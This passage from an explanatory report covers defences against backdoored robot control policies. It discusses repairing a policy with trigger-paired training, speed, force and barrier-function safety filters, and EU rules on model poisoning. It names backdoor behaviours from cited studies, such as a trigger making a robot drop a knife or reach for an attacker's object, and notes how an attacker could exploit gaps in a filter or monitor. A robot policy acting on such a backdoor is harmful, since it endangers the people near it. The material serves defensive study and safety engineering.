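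*AuthGuard-R* suggests preparing a few emergency actions in advance, such as stopping, removing a dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position or asking for help, and setting conditions for when the robot may use each one. The right choice depends on what the robot is doing. Releasing the gripper helps if it has closed on someone's hand, but if the gripper is holding a knife, releasing it is what DropVLA's attacker wants. The emergency action also has to come from separate software, because a backdoored policy can't be relied on to move the arm to a safe position.

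An attacker could exploit a monitor that stops the robot. In *Silent Sabotage*, the attacker's only aim was to make the robot stand still. Someone who knew what set off the monitor could do the same without a backdoor, just by putting an odd object on the table. This might cost a factory money or, worse, delay a hospital patient's medicine.

The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how much disruption or danger each stop causes. Nine needless pauses a day might only be annoying on a sorting line, where a worker can glance at the table and press a button, but that many needless emergency stops would make a car more dangerous than many backdoors would.

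### Using a caught trigger to repair the policy

Once the robot has stopped safely, its owner may want to repair the policy instead of throwing it away. *TMT* proposes a repair that takes the correct actions from the backdoored policy itself. The researchers take two copies of the policy and freeze one. They then set up the same scene twice, with and without the trigger, and run the frozen copy on the clean version. They apply the resulting movement in both scenes, which keeps them in step and produces pairs of observations that differ mainly in the trigger.

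The other copy learns to give the clean answer to both observations in each pair. If $o$ is the clean observation and $\tilde o$ the triggered one, training minimises

$$\lVert\pi_{\text{new}}(o)-\pi_{\text{old}}(o)\rVert^2+\lVert\pi_{\text{new}}(\tilde o)-\pi_{\text{old}}(o)\rVert^2$$

The first term preserves the robot's normal skill, and the second trains it to ignore the trigger.

| Attack | Success with the trigger, before → after | Success without it, before → after |
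|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 0% → 92.2% | 94.0% → 91.8% |
| GoBA | 0.4% → 94.8% | 95.0% → 94.6% |
| DropVLA | 0% → 95.5% | 94.0% → 94.4% |

These results are preliminary, according to the researchers, but much better than those of most repairs in the previous chapter. The method needs no trusted clean model, but it requires paired observations that show the trigger, so a buyer who only suspects a backdoor cannot use it. An owner whose monitor has caught a backdoor would have to identify the trigger from the saved images and then reproduce it.

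The pairs are easy to make in a simulator, where a program can add or remove an object without changing anything else. With a real arm, someone would have to repeat each movement in two matching scenes, and small differences would build up whenever the arm touched something. Painting over the trigger in saved images, as TrustVLA does, might provide the clean half of each pair with less work, but neither study tested this.

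## Can physical safeguards contain a policy that cannot be trusted?

Monitoring and repair both depend on noticing the backdoor. An owner can instead assume the policy will misbehave one day, and limit what the robot can do when that happens. These limits sit between the policy and the motors, so they apply whatever triggers the backdoor.

### Limits below the policy

The simplest limits are on speed, force and workspace. Speed matters a lot because the energy of an impact grows with the square of the speed. An arm whose moving part has an effective mass of 5 kg carries 2.5 joules at 1 metre per second but about 0.16 joules at 0.25 metres per second. A force limit keeps the arm from pressing harder after contact, for example when it has pinned a hand against a table. A workspace limit keeps the arm inside a region that people stay out of. A protective stop halts the arm if it breaks a limit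 or someone opens a gate.

Industrial arms already have many of these limits. Zhang and colleagues note that if a movement exceeds the limits on position, speed, torque or contact force, the arm's controller may clip it, reject it or stop the arm.

For machines that need a better response than stopping, engineers can use an arrangement called Simplex. A complex controller that nobody can verify runs the machine most of the time, and a switch gives control to a simple, verified backup controller when danger is near. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes this pairing under the broader name of runtime assurance.

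The switch has to act while the backup can still prevent a failure. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) treat a state as recoverable if the backup, starting from there, avoids every failure and ends somewhere it can keep the machine safe. They allow the policy's next action only if it leads to a recoverable state. Suppose the backup is to brake, and braking from 1 metre per second takes 20 cm. An arm moving at that speed towards someone's head 10 cm away is already in an unrecoverable state, because it can't stop in time.

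### A barrier around a person

A control barrier function tightens the limit gradually as danger approaches. Let $d$ be the distance in metres between the arm and the nearest person, and suppose the arm must stay at least half a metre away:

$$h=d-0.5,\qquad \text{approach speed}\le 2h \text{ per second}$$

At 0.8 metres, $h$ is 0.3 and the arm may approach at up to 0.6 metres per second. At 0.6 metres it may approach at up to 0.2 metres per second, and at 0.5 metres it may not approach any further. If the arm starts at 0.8 metres and always approaches as fast as the rule allows, it is 0.54 metres away after one second and 0.505 after two, and it never crosses the boundary.

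A safety filter applies such a rule by changing the policy's command as little as possible. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, write this as

$$u_{\text{safe}}=\arg\min_u\lVert u-u_{\text{VLA}}\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\dot h\ge-\alpha(h)$$

where $u_{\text{VLA}}$ is the policy's command, $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes, and $\alpha(h)$ is $2h$ in the example. At 0.8 metres, a command to approach at 0.4 metres per second passes unchanged, while a command to approach at 1 metre per second becomes 0.6.

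The rule limits how fast the gap between the arm and a person closes, so the person's movement counts too. If someone 0.8 metres away walks towards the arm at 0.4 metres per second, the arm may approach at only 0.2 metres per second. If they keep walking at that speed, the arm must be backing away at 0.4 metres per second by the time they reach the boundary.

### What the guarantee assumes

If the arm starts outside the boundary and the rule holds at every moment, the arm never comes within half a metre of the person. The proof covers a backdoored policy because it assumes nothing about the policy, but it relies on substantial assumptions about the rest of the system.

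One assumption is that the sensor is accurate. If it overestimates every distance by 0.2 metres, the arm can come within 0.3 metres of the person, and if it misses the person, the rule never takes effect.

The arm must also be able to brake hard enough to follow the rule. An arm moving at the maximum speed 0.8 metres from the person has to slow at 1.2 metres per second squared. If a heavy load limits its braking to 0.5 metres per second squared, it will travel 0.36 metres before stopping, which leaves it 0.44 metres from the person.

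The filter also needs a correct model of how each command moves the arm. The elbow is harder to model than the hand, because a seven-joint arm can move its elbow in several ways while its hand follows the same path.

Hu and colleagues prove that the robot's hand won't hit an obstacle if the system has identified the right obstacle and its geometric models fully enclose both the obstacle and the hand. The theorem doesn't cover the rest of the arm. Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, extends the protection to the wrist and forearm. Agarwal acknowledges that the real system, which estimates distances from images and updates them periodically, doesn't meet the conditions for a guarantee, and treats the results as empirical.

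Sometimes no command satisfies the rule, for example when a person moves towards the arm too quickly. Agarwal's filter then executes the policy's original command. That may be tolerable with a clumsy policy, but with a backdoored one it removes the protection when it is most needed. The filter in *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes an emergency stop instead.

### Physical limits and wrong tasks

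A physical limit works only against misbehaviour that someone can describe physically.

| Behaviour | Possible limit | Likely effect of a filter |
|---|---|---|
| Striking a person | Distance, speed and force | Slows or stops the arm, if it detects the person |
| Leaving the workspace | Position | Stops the arm at the boundary |
| Dropping a part | A special rule about the gripper | Usually none, because opening the gripper breaks no general limit |
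| Putting the right object in the wrong place | None without knowing the task | None |

The workspace limit is the easiest to enforce on a fixed arm, because sensors in the joints give its position without a camera.

Hu and colleagues' filter limits the hand's movement and rotation but does not restrict the gripper, so an attack like DropVLA's would probably get past it. An engineer could prevent the gripper from opening until its load rests on something. This might have stopped the industrial arms from dropping screws in mid-air, but it would also stop a robot from deliberately dropping screws into a box.

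Putting an object in the wrong place is a task-level harm. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a robot inserting a battery backwards, which no limit on its motion would prevent. A plan checker might catch the mistake, but only if the robot has a separate planner.

The object a robot holds also affects which movements are safe. A force that is harmless from a padded gripper can drive a knife into someone's hand. A 20 cm blade pointing at a person reduces a 0.5 metre safety margin to 0.3 metres, unless the filter treats the knife as part of the arm. A hot pan can spill if the robot tilts it, even when the arm is far from any boundary.

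In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot handling metal objects near charged batteries. An object can short-circuit a battery when it comes close to both terminals at once, so the danger depends on the object's size and angle. They compared several responses to a dangerous command. Holding the arm still cut task success by 28 to 30 percentage points compared with retreating, without reducing the hazard. Making the smallest correction that satisfied the safety rule left substantially more hazard than retreating did.

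### Results on vision-language-action models

Hu and colleagues built SafeLIBERO, a version of LIBERO with obstacles near the target or in the arm's path. The studies below all used the policy π0.5 on SafeLIBERO or an extension of it. One of them, *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026), protects the whole arm and anything it is holding.

| Filter | What it guards | Runs with a collision, without → with filter | Tasks completed, without → with filter |
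|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Hand, fixed obstacles | 82.9% → 31.1% | 57.8% → 67.5% |
| Park and colleagues | Hand, moving obstacles | 76.3% → 26.9% | 69.4% → 69.1% |
| Agarwal | Gripper, wrist and forearm, mostly moving obstacles | 65.6% → 27.3% | 62.9% → 61.4% |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | Whole arm and held object, fixed obstacles | 76.9% → 8.8% | 49.1% → 55.5% |

The studies used different scenes and counted collisions differently, so the rows don't give a fair ranking. When Wilkinson and colleagues reran Hu and colleagues' filter under their own rules, the robot collided in 27.0% of runs and completed 68.1% of its tasks. The two filters had almost equal shares of successful, collision-free runs, at 52.1% for the whole-arm filter and 54.4% for the older one.

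The robot collided in 8.8% of runs when the whole-arm filter also protected the held object, and in 23.3% when it did not.

No filter in the table prevents every collision, even though each is based on a mathematical rule. Hu and colleagues attribute most of their remaining collisions to perception errors, such as choosing the wrong obstacle or underestimating its size.

Wilkinson and colleagues also ran their filter on a real Franka arm. The policy received a new observation ten times a second and returned 16 movements each time. The filter checked the arm's motion against a separate map of the scene 150 times a second, so it could respond to a hand that appeared partway through an action chunk, unlike a monitor that must wait for the policy's next observation. In a continuous trial, the arm put a banana in a bowl twice while a person and a ball repeatedly got in its way, and the measured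 safety margin stayed positive throughout. They don't report a success rate over repeated trials.

Agarwal reports that a small SO-101 arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. Chance alone would produce a gap this wide in only about one comparison in 90. But someone moved the hazard by hand, so the two sets of runs were not identical. The arm completed its task in 11 runs with the filter and 13 without.

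### Hazards that are hard to write down

Spilling is easy to recognise in a picture but hard to express as a distance or a speed. A latent safety filter learns such hazards from images, using a world model to predict what an action will lead to. The filter assigns each state $s$ a safety value:

$$V(s)=\min\left\{h(s),\;\max_a V(f(s,a))\right\}$$

Here $h(s)$ is negative if a failure is happening now, and $f(s,a)$ is the predicted state after action $a$. The value is negative if even the best sequence of later actions leads to a failure. The value could therefore become negative when a robot jerks up the closed end of an open bag, before anything falls out.

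*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) tested a safety filter on a real robot arm lifting a bag of sweets. When a person steering the arm tried to lift the bag too sharply, the filter took over and prevented a spill. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) reports that a filter that takes over abruptly can stop a policy from lifting the bag at all, and proposes smoother corrections.

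Learned filters also depend on predictions that may be wrong. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) warns that a world model may predict the wrong future in situations missing from its training data. A trigger could create such a situation.

Newer filters let the user specify what to avoid. *AnySafe* (2025) takes an image of the unwanted outcome. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) uses written instructions such as "avoid the milk box". In one simulated task, its camera-based filter cut collisions from 76% to 46% of runs, but task success fell from 100% to 40%.

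Tabbara and colleagues also tried a task rule that required a robot to stack coloured blocks in a given order. Its ordinary controller always reached for the wrong block first. With the filter, the robot picked only correct blocks in 80% of runs with three blocks and 64% with four. This is some evidence that a filter could stop a robot from moving the wrong object, though the robot never finished the four-block stack.

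Training such a filter requires a way to label failures. Tabbara and colleagues asked eleven vision-language models whether a scene showed a violation, such as a toppled bottle. The most accurate model recognised 56.4% of the violations and 95.2% of the safe scenes. The newest models of late 2026 may do better.

### No test against a backdoor

None of these studies ran its filter on a backdoored policy.

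The proof for a barrier function would still apply to a backdoored policy if its assumptions held, but the collision rates might not, because π0.5 hit obstacles by accident in these tests. An attacker who knew about a filter could design a backdoor to exploit its gaps.

The statistical guarantees of learned filters may not hold against an attacker. Mootz and colleagues set each filter's alarm threshold so that it would accept about 2% of hazardous actions. The guarantee applies only if hazards during use resemble those in the calibration data, which came from random actions, and an attacker has no reason to choose similar hazards.

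A direct test should be fairly cheap, since researchers already have backdoored policies for LIBERO and SafeLIBERO adds obstacles to the same tasks.

### Why the filter needs its own sensors

If a person is 0.6 metres from the arm but a poisoned perception model reports 1.5 metres, the filter applies the rule above and limits the approach speed to 2 metres per second instead of 0.2. If the person is missing from the model's output, as the rider is in BadDreamer's forecasts, the filter applies no limit.

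Some recent filters rely on the policy they are supposed to restrain. Park and colleagues use the attention inside the VLA to identify the object it is reaching for, then remove that object from the list of obstacles. This saves time and lets a clean policy pick up its target. But if a backdoor like GoBA's made the policy reach for the attacker's object, the filter would probably remove that object from the list too. Tabbara and colleagues' camera-based filter takes its input from π0.5's vision-language backbone, so if it were used to restrain π0.5, a backdoor in the backbone could affect both the policy and the filter.

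A filter that relies on a shared representation can fail even without an attacker. Mootz and colleagues simulated a ball moving through a maze with a block in a random position. The block appeared in the camera images but not in the ball's other sensor readings. During training, the world model's encoder had learned to discard the block, presumably because predicting the ball's motion didn't require it. In all 600 pairs of scenes tested, a filter using that encoder made the same decision whether or not the block was in the way.

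| | Filter sharing the planner's encoder | Filter with a separate encoder |
|---|---|---|
| All hazardous actions accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| Hazards caused by the block accepted | 15.3% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 16.1% |
| Reachable goals reached | 39% | 72% |

The two filters look equally safe in the top row because most hazards came from the walls. An owner who tested only the overall rate would miss the blind spot. The separate encoder also let the planner do more of its job, so independence improved usefulness as well as safety. These results come from one simulated maze.

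A separate encoder doesn't help if the policy and the filter use the same faulty or blocked camera. Agarwal's real arm, for example, used one external camera for both. Wilkinson and colleagues built their filter's map with two lidars and two stereo cameras, without using the policy's internal activity, but they had to erase the target object and its destination from the map so that the arm could touch them. If the object detector mistook another object for the target, the filter would stop protecting that object.

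In Agarwal's simulations, a vision-language model chose which object to protect, and in 6 of 624 runs a wrong description made the filter guard the wrong one. A downloaded detector could also have its own backdoor. A simple laser scanner that measures distance may therefore be easier to trust to protect people than a model that must recognise them.

### The cost in speed and usefulness

Under the half-metre rule, moving from 0.8 to 0.55 metres takes at least 0.9 seconds, compared with 0.25 seconds at a constant 1 metre per second. The rule also prevents the arm from handing anyone a cup. To allow a handover, the owner has to relax the distance limit and rely on low speed and force, which protect people less well if the cup contains boiling water.

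Filters can also leave the policy in situations it can't handle. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) points out that corrections can put a robot in situations its demonstrations didn't cover, and proposes training on more varied ones. Hu and colleagues saw this when their filter pushed the arm higher than it had been in training, and the policy then behaved erratically. *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a related problem, in which small corrections keep an arm from hitting an obstacle but don't get it around the obstacle.

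With a safety filter, some runs are safe only because the robot doesn't finish its job. In Agarwal's tests with fixed obstacles, the share of runs that avoided the hazard but failed the task rose from 1.5% without a filter to 21.9% with one. Wilkinson and colleagues' filter lowered task success in the Object suite from 49.5% to 39.0%, although it raised average success across all four suites.

Computing time is a smaller problem. Hu and colleagues' correction took about 0.4 milliseconds, and Agarwal's took 2.2 milliseconds or less in 99% of steps. Park and colleagues' full system, which tracks every object, took 49 milliseconds, almost all of the 50 milliseconds available when a robot makes 20 movements a second.

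### From a fenced arm to a car

A robot arm behind a fence is the easiest machine to contain. If opening the gate cuts power to the motors, a person can enter safely without having to trust the policy. The arm can still ruin products or throw something over the fence, so the owner has to choose the fence and the load with those risks in mind.

A home robot can't work behind a fence, and it may have to touch people to help them. A light arm with low speed and force limits can make many collisions harmless, but a slow robot can still leave a knife on a bed or put bleach in a cup. Keeping knives and chemicals out of the robot's reach may protect its owner more than slowing it down.

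Stopping a humanoid may make it fall and cause the injury the safeguard was meant to prevent. If a 50 kg robot falls and its centre of mass drops 0.7 metres, it releases about 340 joules, over 2,000 times the energy of the slow arm in the earlier example. *SoK* (2025), a survey of humanoid security, describes a system that compares a robot with a simulated copy and triggers a safe stop when the robot's behaviour breaks a rule. On a humanoid, a safe stop might mean kneeling or sitting without losing balance. The backup controller then has to solve a difficult control problem, and verifying it is much harder than verifying a brake.

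A car has a similar problem at higher speed. At 30 metres per second, a car braking at 7 metres per second squared needs about 64 metres to stop. An independent radar and brake can prevent some collisions even if the driving policy ignores an obstacle. But to leave a motorway safely, a backup system has to find a gap, change lanes and reach the shoulder, which requires perception and planning. If those come from the same poisoned model, the backup may fail along with the policy.

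## What do rules and suppliers' practices require?

A buyer who can't fully inspect or contain a policy has to rely on what its suppliers did before delivery. Four European Union laws govern parts of that work. The Machinery Regulation sets safety requirements for machines, the AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, and the Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of hardware and software that connect to a device or network. The revised Product Liability Directive determines who pays when a defective product hurts someone. Most of the main duties under these laws did not yet apply in early December 2026.

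| Duty | Who has to meet it | Starts |
|---|---|---|
| Report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents (Cyber Resilience Act) | Product manufacturer | 11 September 2026 |
| Compensate injured people under the new rules (Product Liability Directive) | Manufacturer of the product or the defective component | For products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |
| Protect safety software against corruption (Machinery Regulation) | Machine manufacturer | 20 January 2027 |
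| Check third-party components and list them (Cyber Resilience Act) | Product manufacturer | 11 December 2027 |
| Guard against data and model poisoning (AI Act, Article 15) | Provider of high-risk AI in products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Meet equivalent AI requirements for machinery | Machine manufacturer | By 2 August 2028 |

### Protecting a policy that is already corrupt

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, requires manufacturers to identify the software and data critical to a machine's safety and protect them against accidental or intentional corruption. The machine must be able to show which software it needs to operate safely and must collect evidence of any change to its software.

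These duties are most useful against tampering after delivery. If someone swaps the policy file on a factory robot, the machine should record the change. But if the policy already had a backdoor when the manufacturer received it, even perfect protection of the file would leave the backdoor in place.

Other requirements apply regardless of when the corruption happened. Control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties, and errors in their logic must not lead to hazardous situations. Manufacturers must also pay particular attention to preventing anything the machine holds from falling. This seems to cover the screws dropped by the industrial arms, at least where a falling part could hurt someone.

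The manufacturer has to assess these risks, but the safety requirements don't specify a test for backdoors. They also allow a machine to fall short of an objective that is beyond the state of the art, as long as it comes as close as possible. A manufacturer could argue that ruling out every backdoor is such an objective.

The regulation requires stricter assessment, involving an independent body, for machine-learning systems that perform a safety function and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". A learned person detector that stops a robot arm might qualify, but a policy that only moves cups probably would not. The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it's unclear whether the term includes a network whose weights stay fixed after training, as a VLA's usually do.

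The Machinery Regulation doesn't apply to machines built for temporary use in research laboratories, and it excludes some household appliances, which could include some home robots. But a factory that builds a robot for its own use counts as the manufacturer and has a manufacturer's duties, even if it never sells the robot.

Manufacturers often use technical standards to show that they meet such requirements. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, addresses cybersecurity where it affects safety. But EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, notes that harmonised standards on AI are not yet available under the Machinery Regulation. The safety requirements still apply without those standards.

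### The law that names poisoning

Article 15 of the AI Act fits the problem better. The law firm Lewis Silkin lists data poisoning and model poisoning among the vulnerabilities that a high-risk system's security measures should address where appropriate. iTeh Standards' entry for the draft European standard *prEN 18282* describes model poisoning as manipulating pre-trained components used in training. Both kinds of poisoning can happen long before a robot reaches its buyer.

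The distinction resembles the one in the NIST taxonomy described in the first chapter, which classifies attacks but imposes no duties.

Article 15 places the duty on the provider of the finished system. The European Commission's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act*, a report on the original proposal for the law, explains that a model is not an AI system on its own and that the cybersecurity requirement applies to the whole system. A company that builds a robot around a downloaded VLA would therefore have to account for the VLA's security, even if the company did not help train it.

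Article 15 will not apply directly to most robot arms, though. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery out of the part of the AI Act where the high-risk requirements apply directly. The European Commission must now add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the AI Act's rules on cybersecurity, quality management, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents.

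Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, argue that this leaves safeguards for workers uncertain for two years. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, an explanation of the new text, describes the protection as moved rather than dropped. Both views are partly right. According to Cooley, a law firm, the AI Act's rules for AI in regulated products were originally due on 2 August 2027, so they would not have applied to machinery immediately anyway. The Omnibus postponed them by a year and made them dependent on the Commission finishing its work on time. The European Parliament or the Council can also block the result.

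Until specific standards exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers can use the AI Act's standards to support a claim that their high-risk systems comply. Ståhl and Romani object that standards can't create protections the law doesn't guarantee. This matters for poisoning because a company can choose not to follow the standards.

Ståhl and Romani also describe a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker and never applies the emergency brake. In their example, the forklift keeps no record that would show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. The Machinery Regulation requires some systems to record data about safety decisions and keep it for a year, but only in machines with "self-evolving" behaviour. That record is meant for authorities checking compliance, not for the driver.

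A surgical robot would probably stay under the AI Act's direct rules, because medical devices were not moved out of them. But the Omnibus confirms a grace period for existing designs. A manufacturer that lawfully sells one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A backdoored policy could remain in new robots well after August 2028 without an Article 15 assessment.

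Cars have separate rules. UN Regulation 155, which has applied to all new cars in the EU since July 2024, requires a carmaker to run a cybersecurity management system that covers development, production and use, and to manage risks from its suppliers. Those suppliers could include an outside company that labels driving data, like the attacker in Chen and colleagues' study. But the regulation's list of threats focuses mainly on threats such as hacked servers, communications and updates, so a carmaker might follow it closely without checking the training data for poison.

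### Checking components from strangers

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) requires manufacturers to exercise due diligence when they integrate third-party components, so that those components don't compromise the product's security. The duty explicitly covers free software that nobody has sold. A downloaded policy probably counts as a component. If it does, a robot manufacturer will not be able to excuse itself by saying that someone else trained the policy.

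The same law bars manufacturers from putting products on sale with known exploitable vulnerabilities. An honest manufacturer wouldn't know about a hidden backdoor, so the due-diligence duty matters more. The law doesn't specify how thoroughly a manufacturer must check a policy. Testing and scanning the policy might reveal some backdoors, but reading the supplier's description probably wouldn't reveal any.

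Complying with the Cyber Resilience Act can also count towards Article 15 of the AI Act. The Cyber Resilience Act's own security requirements don't mention poisoning, but the manufacturer's declaration must show that the product reaches the level of protection Article 15 requires, so a general security check should not be enough.

The people who could most easily poison a policy have few duties. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) summarises non-binding guidance that the Commission adopted in July 2026. Under that guidance, someone who contributes to open-source software without controlling its releases is not responsible for its compliance. Software offered free generally doesn't count as placed on the market, although it can if the publisher uses it to make money from other products. A robotics company that gave away a policy to sell more of its robot arms might therefore have a manufacturer's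 duties, while a hobbyist who uploaded 15 demonstrations would not.

The law may still cover a policy that runs outside the robot. It usually excludes software that people only use remotely, but it includes remote processing if the manufacturer is responsible for it and the product can't perform one of its functions without it. A policy would meet both conditions if it ran on the manufacturer's own server and the robot needed it to work.

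Reporting duties have already begun, according to *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a page from Ireland's national cybersecurity centre (NCSC Ireland). A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability must send an early warning within 24 hours, more details within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. From 11 December 2027, a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a third-party component must also tell the component's maintainer.

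The reporting duties that have already begun also cover robots sold before the rest of the law applies. But Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, points out that these duties depend on what the manufacturer knows, and that the law doesn't require manufacturers to search older products for problems. If a factory records a failure triggered by a backdoor as a bad grip, it may never be reported.

### What a signature proves

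A supplier can sign a model so that buyers can check where the file came from. The supplier first calculates the file's fingerprint, a short number that changes if anyone alters the file. It then uses a private key to turn the fingerprint into a signature, which anyone can check with the matching public key:

$$\sigma=\text{Sign}\big(k_{\text{private}},H(m)\big),\qquad \text{Verify}\big(k_{\text{public}},H(m),\sigma\big)=\text{true}$$

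Here $m$ is the model file, $H(m)$ is its fingerprint and $\sigma$ is the signature.

Suppose a lab unknowingly trains a policy on 320 clean episodes and three poisoned ones, then signs the policy before a buyer downloads it. The signature is valid because the file hasn't changed since the lab signed it. The signature check would detect a later change to the file, but it can't detect poisoning that happened during training.

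The signature shows that the file is the one the lab signed. Whether the file is trustworthy depends on the data, the training and the people involved. A training service could sign a policy it had deliberately backdoored, and an unsigned policy from a hobbyist could be clean.

Hugging Face scans uploaded files for malware and developed safetensors, a format that stores weights without code that could run when someone loads them. Both measures protect the buyer's computer, but a backdoored policy is only numbers, so it can pass a malware scan and be stored in a safetensors file.

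### Tracing each demonstration

A buyer needs records of where the data came from to judge what happened before signing. A useful record would identify who made a demonstration, when and on which robot, and list any later changes. Such records might have exposed the poisoned Lego episodes, because Bühler and Schutera made them by editing copies of clean ones. Records would not expose someone who deliberately performed the wrong movement with a trigger object on the table, because that recording would be genuine.

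Records also help after an incident. If an investigator traces a backdoor to one contributor, the dataset's owner can use them to find everything else that person supplied and identify the models trained on it.

Current records often fall well short of this. Many of the LeRobot community datasets used for SmolVLA lacked even a clear task description. The Open X-Embodiment contribution form includes a question about where the data came from, but an answer about a whole dataset doesn't show who recorded each episode.

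Robot-model developers also differ in how much outsiders can examine. OpenVLA's training data came from Open X-Embodiment, whose recordings are public, so a buyer can inspect them. Physical Intelligence trained the original π0 model mostly on recordings from its own robots. That gives strangers fewer opportunities to poison the data, but a buyer has to rely more on the company's own checks.

A list of components can help identify which robots are affected once someone finds a problem. The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to list at least the top-level software dependencies. A list for a robot built on SmolVLA could include that model without including any of the 481 datasets used to train it. If one of those datasets turned out to be poisoned, the manufacturer would need a more detailed record to know that its robot was affected.

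Checking contributors' identities would make it riskier to upload bad data, though an attacker could still use a stolen account. Limiting how much each person may contribute would help less. If three episodes are enough for an attack, as they were in the Lego study, almost any useful limit would allow that many.

### Updates that fix or spread a backdoor

The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to distribute updates securely and, where technically feasible, to separate security fixes from changes in function. Separating them is difficult for a learned policy, because retraining it to remove a backdoor may also change how the robot grips a cup. The owner may then have to repeat safety tests before installing an urgent fix.

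Even a secure update system can deliver a poisoned policy to every robot in a fleet. The manufacturer can reduce this risk by updating a few robots first and keeping the previous version available. But a small trial probably won't reveal a backdoor if the trigger never appears, and returning to the previous version helps only if that version is clean.

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a company that substantially modifies a product and makes it available on the market takes on a manufacturer's duties for the affected part, or for the whole product if the change affects its overall security. This could apply to a company that fine-tunes a robot's policy and resells the robot.

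### Who pays for an injury

Suppose a company downloads a free base model, pays a service to fine-tune it and sells a home robot that runs it. A trigger then makes the robot drop a hot pan on someone. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, the injured person can claim against the robot's manufacturer without proving carelessness, but must show that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the injury.

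The directive treats software as a product, so the manufacturer of a defective software component can be liable too. The publisher of the free base model would normally be exempt if it supplied the model outside a commercial activity. The robot manufacturer would remain liable for the defect, even though an attacker had helped cause the injury. It might recover some of the compensation it paid from the fine-tuning service, but finding the person who uploaded the poisoned data could be impossible.

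Someone whose only evidence is a burn and a broken pan would find it very hard to prove that a backdoor exists. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. A court can also presume a defect if the product violated a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury, so a manufacturer that skipped its security duties would have a weaker defense.

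The manufacturer's best defence may be that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. Some countries can restrict this defence. A manufacturer might cite the proof that some backdoors are undetectable, but that proof would not help much if an existing audit or scan could have found the backdoor in its robot. Better detection methods would therefore make the defence harder to use, even for a manufacturer that had never tried them.

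The directive doesn't cover damage to property used only for professional purposes. If a backdoored arm ruined a factory's products without injuring anyone, the factory would have to rely on its contract, its insurance or other national law. Before buying the arm, the factory could ask the supplier to accept liability for such a loss in writing and to keep the training records needed to investigate it.
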